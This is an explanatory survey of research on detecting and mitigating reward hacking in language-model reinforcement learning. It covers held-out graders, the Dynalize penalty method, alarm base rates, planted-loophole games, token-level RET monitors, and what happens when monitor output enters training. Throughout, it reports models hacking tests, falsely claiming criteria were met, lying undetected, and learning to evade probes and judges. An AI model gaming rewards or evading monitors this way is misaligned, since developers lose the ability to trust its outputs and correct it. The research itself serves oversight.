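The judge's score is the sum of quality and bias, where bias covers everything the judge wrongly favours, such as length or flattery. If the average score rises from 6 to 8, quality may have risen by 2, or it may have fallen by 1 while bias rose by 3. The score curve is the same in both cases. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

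Like a pass rate, a score with a maximum can stop changing. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on a weighted list of criteria that increasingly claimed its answers met them, even when the derivation the prompt asked for was missing. The judge could give such answers high scores. After 600 steps, all eight answers got full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the score no longer distinguished the answers within those groups. To expose the false claims, the researchers had a judge regrade the suspicious answers and quote the text that supported each content criterion.

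### Measurements that separate improvement from exploitation

Four further measurements help to show why a reward is rising.

| Measurement | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Answers shrink to stubs or keep growing | Worse content at the same length |
| Likelihood given the request alone | A large fall (stubs) or a large rise (repetition) | Fluent text that is false |
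| Held-out grader | Its score falls while the reward rises | Weaknesses that both graders share |
| Sample of full transcripts | The same phrase or shortcut in answers to unrelated prompts | Rare violations |

The first two take almost no work to track, but a change in either can be harmless. For example, a model that learns to show its working will write longer answers. The held-out grader gives more direct evidence. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), two judges grade the same answers every 20 training steps. One supplies the training reward, and the other, the held-out grader, is a stronger model from a different family. If the held-out grader is always half a point too harsh, its whole score curve is half a point lower, but this can't make the curve fall while the reward rises. The warning sign is therefore a growing gap between the curves. This holds only for a fixed bias. If the held-out grader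 gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, its curve can fall even though quality hasn't.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models as the held-out grader and takes their unanimous judgment on each criterion. The panel and the training verifier apply the same criteria and weights, so any difference between their scores comes from how they judge. If an answer exploits an incomplete list of criteria, both graders would pass it, so the comparison can't reveal the problem.

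### Dynalize: reading samples during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the reading of samples. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a learned reward model as the main source of reward. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and adds at most one new penalty. A smaller judge checks every training answer against the active penalties, each of which is a yes/no question. The reward is then

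reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

and a penalty lapses once none of the answers in a step triggers it.

They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, replying as a counsellor and writing short stories. They estimated true quality with external benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Task and reward | Benchmark at its best | Benchmark at step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
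|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the score kept rising while the benchmark results peaked and then fell. Anyone who chose between the final models by reward-model score would have picked the worse one in both tasks.

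The transcripts show what the score was measuring. By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A sensible test of single replies would pass one that begins with "Okay", because the problem is visible only across many replies. Some habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The story prompts came from an online forum, and the share of reasoning texts that named it rose from 1% to 59%.

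Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues expanded the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 more that favoured answers without the known habits. The new reward model's score again rose while the counselling benchmark score peaked and fell, and most of the habits Dynalize then found were new.

Each comparison used only one run per method, and the model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, though two other judges gave similar results for counselling. Dynalize can detect a habit only after it has appeared. The "Okay" habit grew just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it.

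Small samples are good at finding common habits. If 20% of answers share a habit, at least two of 32 randomly chosen answers will show it 99% of the time. But if one answer in 1,000 breaks a rule, a sample of 32 has only a 3% chance of including a violation. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 answers.

### From a suspicion score to an alarm

To catch rare violations, a developer needs a monitor that checks every text. Many monitors produce a graded suspicion score, such as a judge's rating or a probability computed from the model's internal signals. The developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every text that scores above it. The detection rate d is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of non-violating texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

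How much an alarm means also depends on the base rate b, the share of all texts that are violations. The share of alarms that are real is

d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

Suppose 1 text in 1,000 is a violation, the detection rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Among 100,000 texts there are 100 violations, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other texts. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. The table gives this share for other base rates with the same detection rate.

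| Violations | Real alarms, 1% false-alarm rate | Real alarms, 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

A second check of the flagged texts helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first monitor, it would keep about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be real.

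When violations are rare, the number of alarms is a poor measure of trends in them. If violations double from 1 to 2 in 1,000 texts, the share that the first monitor flags rises only from 1.09% to 1.19%.

Developers can set a detector's threshold by its false-alarm rate or by the share of violations it catches. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, usually set it so that 5% of harmless validation texts caused an alarm. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, chose thresholds that caught between 60% and 99% of lies and reported the resulting false-alarm rates. False alarms could rise to impractical levels when the detector checked data unlike its training data, so a threshold needs testing on the kind of text it will be used on.

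### Violations that a program can confirm

Measuring a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates requires texts with known labels. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) get these labels by planting loopholes. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Depending on the game, a model can read the solution in a hidden file, exploit a bug in the game's code, or read or edit its opponent's instructions. A program checks every action and returns 1 if the model uses a planted loophole and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to interpret the model's actions.

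They tested 12 models on series of three games. On average, a model used a loophole in 17.2% of the series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average was 34.8% for the planted bugs and 3.8% for editing the opponent's instructions. In further experiments, most models hacked more often when the games were harder. Forbidding hacking in the prompt reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

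The program reliably detects what the model did, but the same action can have an innocent explanation. A model may open a file while exploring, or trigger a bug by accident because it plays badly. The program also detects only planted loopholes, so a hack rate of zero doesn't rule out other kinds of hacking. Some figures are also imprecise. GPT-5.4's rate of 28% on the planted bugs comes from 7 of 25 series, so its standard error is about nine percentage points.

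Developers could also use planted loopholes to measure other monitors' detection and false-alarm rates, since the program supplies the correct labels. Those rates would apply only to hacks that resemble the planted ones.

### RET: a suspicion score for every token

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor that scores each token from 0 to 1 as the model writes. It uses Representational Effective Theory (RET), a method that condenses a model's internal signals into 128 numbers per token and learns to predict how they change from one token to the next. The researchers trained one of these numbers to indicate reward hacking.

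The monitor was trained before the model had learned to hack. Another language model wrote about 1,000 example answers to programming problems, and about half of the answers exploited the program that ran the tests. The monitor learned from the internal signals of the base model, GPT-OSS-20B, as that model processed these answers. The unchanged monitor was then tested on a later version of the model, which had learned through reinforcement learning to hack in about half of its answers.

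A randomly chosen hacking token scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 99.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.995). The alarm rule flagged a whole response if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others. Some of these 14 "false" alarms may have been useful, because ten of the responses contained reasoning about exploits and the labels came from fixed rules applied only to the final answer. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked at the later model's outputs before settling on the alarm rule, so it may perform worse on new data.

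About half of the test responses were hacked, so 95% of the alarms were real. The base model hacked in only 0.25% of its responses, so with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 5% of alarms on it would be real.

### What a log of verdicts leaves out

Developers can't change the threshold later if the log contains only verdicts. Under the RET rule, a response with 19 tokens above 0.7 gets the same verdict as one with none. Training and monitoring after release may also need different thresholds, because a false alarm may waste one answer during training but a reviewer's time after release. If the log includes the scores, a developer can apply both thresholds to the same texts.

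Yes/no verdicts can also hide a monitor's failure. In one set of experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the monitor's score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. After 720 steps, they fed the 278 known hacked responses through each trained model again, and the alarm never went off. The token scores still separated hacking tokens from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993, but they were now too low to trigger the alarm. A log of verdicts would look the same if the model had stopped hacking. A developer could notice the shift by regularly rescoring a fixed set of known hacks and keeping the scores, which would also help in choosing a new threshold.

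### When the monitor's output enters training

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a monitor during training:

- a graded penalty, in proportion to the suspicion score;
- a thresholded penalty, the same for every flagged answer;
- screening, which drops flagged answers from training.

One study trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code replace the tests, using ten runs per setting. Without a monitor, the model learned to use the loophole in every run. The two monitors were a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals) and a judge that read the answer.

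An example shows how the last two methods differ. Suppose two of four answers hack the tests, the other two fail honestly, and the monitor flags one of the hacks. A successful hack earns 3.5, an honest failure earns 0.5, and the penalty subtracts 3 from the flagged hack's reward. With the penalty, the undetected hack gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other answers gets −0.58. Screening removes the flagged hack, and the undetected one gets +1.41. Both methods strongly reward the undetected hack, but the penalty also pushes the model away from the flagged one, so it teaches the model to distinguish hacks the monitor catches from those it misses.

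In most runs with a thresholded penalty, the model still learned to hack. Larger penalties, lower thresholds and graded penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. A graded penalty always rewards a lower suspicion score, even for an answer already below the alarm threshold. With a graded penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated, and the model learned to give only wrong answers while shifting the internal signals the probe measures.

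Screening with the probe completely prevented this shift, but the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

Models trained against the judge learned to make hacks look like ordinary work. For example, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%. Such features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they probably explain only part of the evasion.

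A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that randomly gave the wrong verdict 10% or 30% of the time. These worked at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that systematic errors can do more damage than random ones.

Lower thresholds, easier problems and stronger judges helped in two other settings. In one, the model learned to fill biographies with invented facts. An improved judge reduced this by 86 percentage points, while an improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the violations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

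Ustaomeroglu and Qu had more success with penalties. They took reward away from flagged tokens and gave flagged responses no credit for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the monitor still recognised nearly all the known hacks after 720 steps. A simple probe suppressed hacking about as well. When they instead added the RET score to the loss, hacking stayed low for roughly 300 steps but eventually returned in all three runs. This method lets training calculate exactly which weight changes lower the score, whereas with a penalty the model has to find evasions by trial and error.

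It is unclear why penalties on a probe worked so much better here than for Wong and colleagues. The models differed, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised individual tokens instead of whole answers. Their count of hacks also relied on rules for three known exploits, so it could have missed new ones.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

Once a monitor affects the reward, fewer alarms can mean either fewer violations or better evasion. A separate monitor that never affects training makes it easier to tell which, because no update rewards the model for exploiting that monitor's mistakes. It helps less the more the two monitors' mistakes overlap. If each misses 20% of violations independently, the second catches 80% of those the first misses, but if both miss the same violations, it catches none of them.

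Similar judges seem to share many weaknesses. In three runs where Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A different kind of check, such as a program that detects planted loopholes or a person who reads transcripts, is less likely to share the training monitor's weaknesses.

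A monitor can also influence training indirectly. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their lie detector only to label training data for a reward model. Flagged answers went to a reliable but expensive labeller, and the rest went to a simulated cheap one that preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. They set the detector so that it caught 99% of lies before training. After training, undetected lies made up 14% of answers from a model with 405 billion parameters and 34% from one with 1 billion. The reward model had learned from labels that favoured undetected lies, so the detector's mistakes affected what the trained model wrote.

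Using a separate monitor to choose among finished models can also favor models that evade it, but much less than training against it does. If a developer trains ten models independently and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, the chance of keeping a model that evades the monitor is at most ten times the chance that any single run produces one. Training against the monitor has no such limit, because each update can build on evasions the model has already learned.
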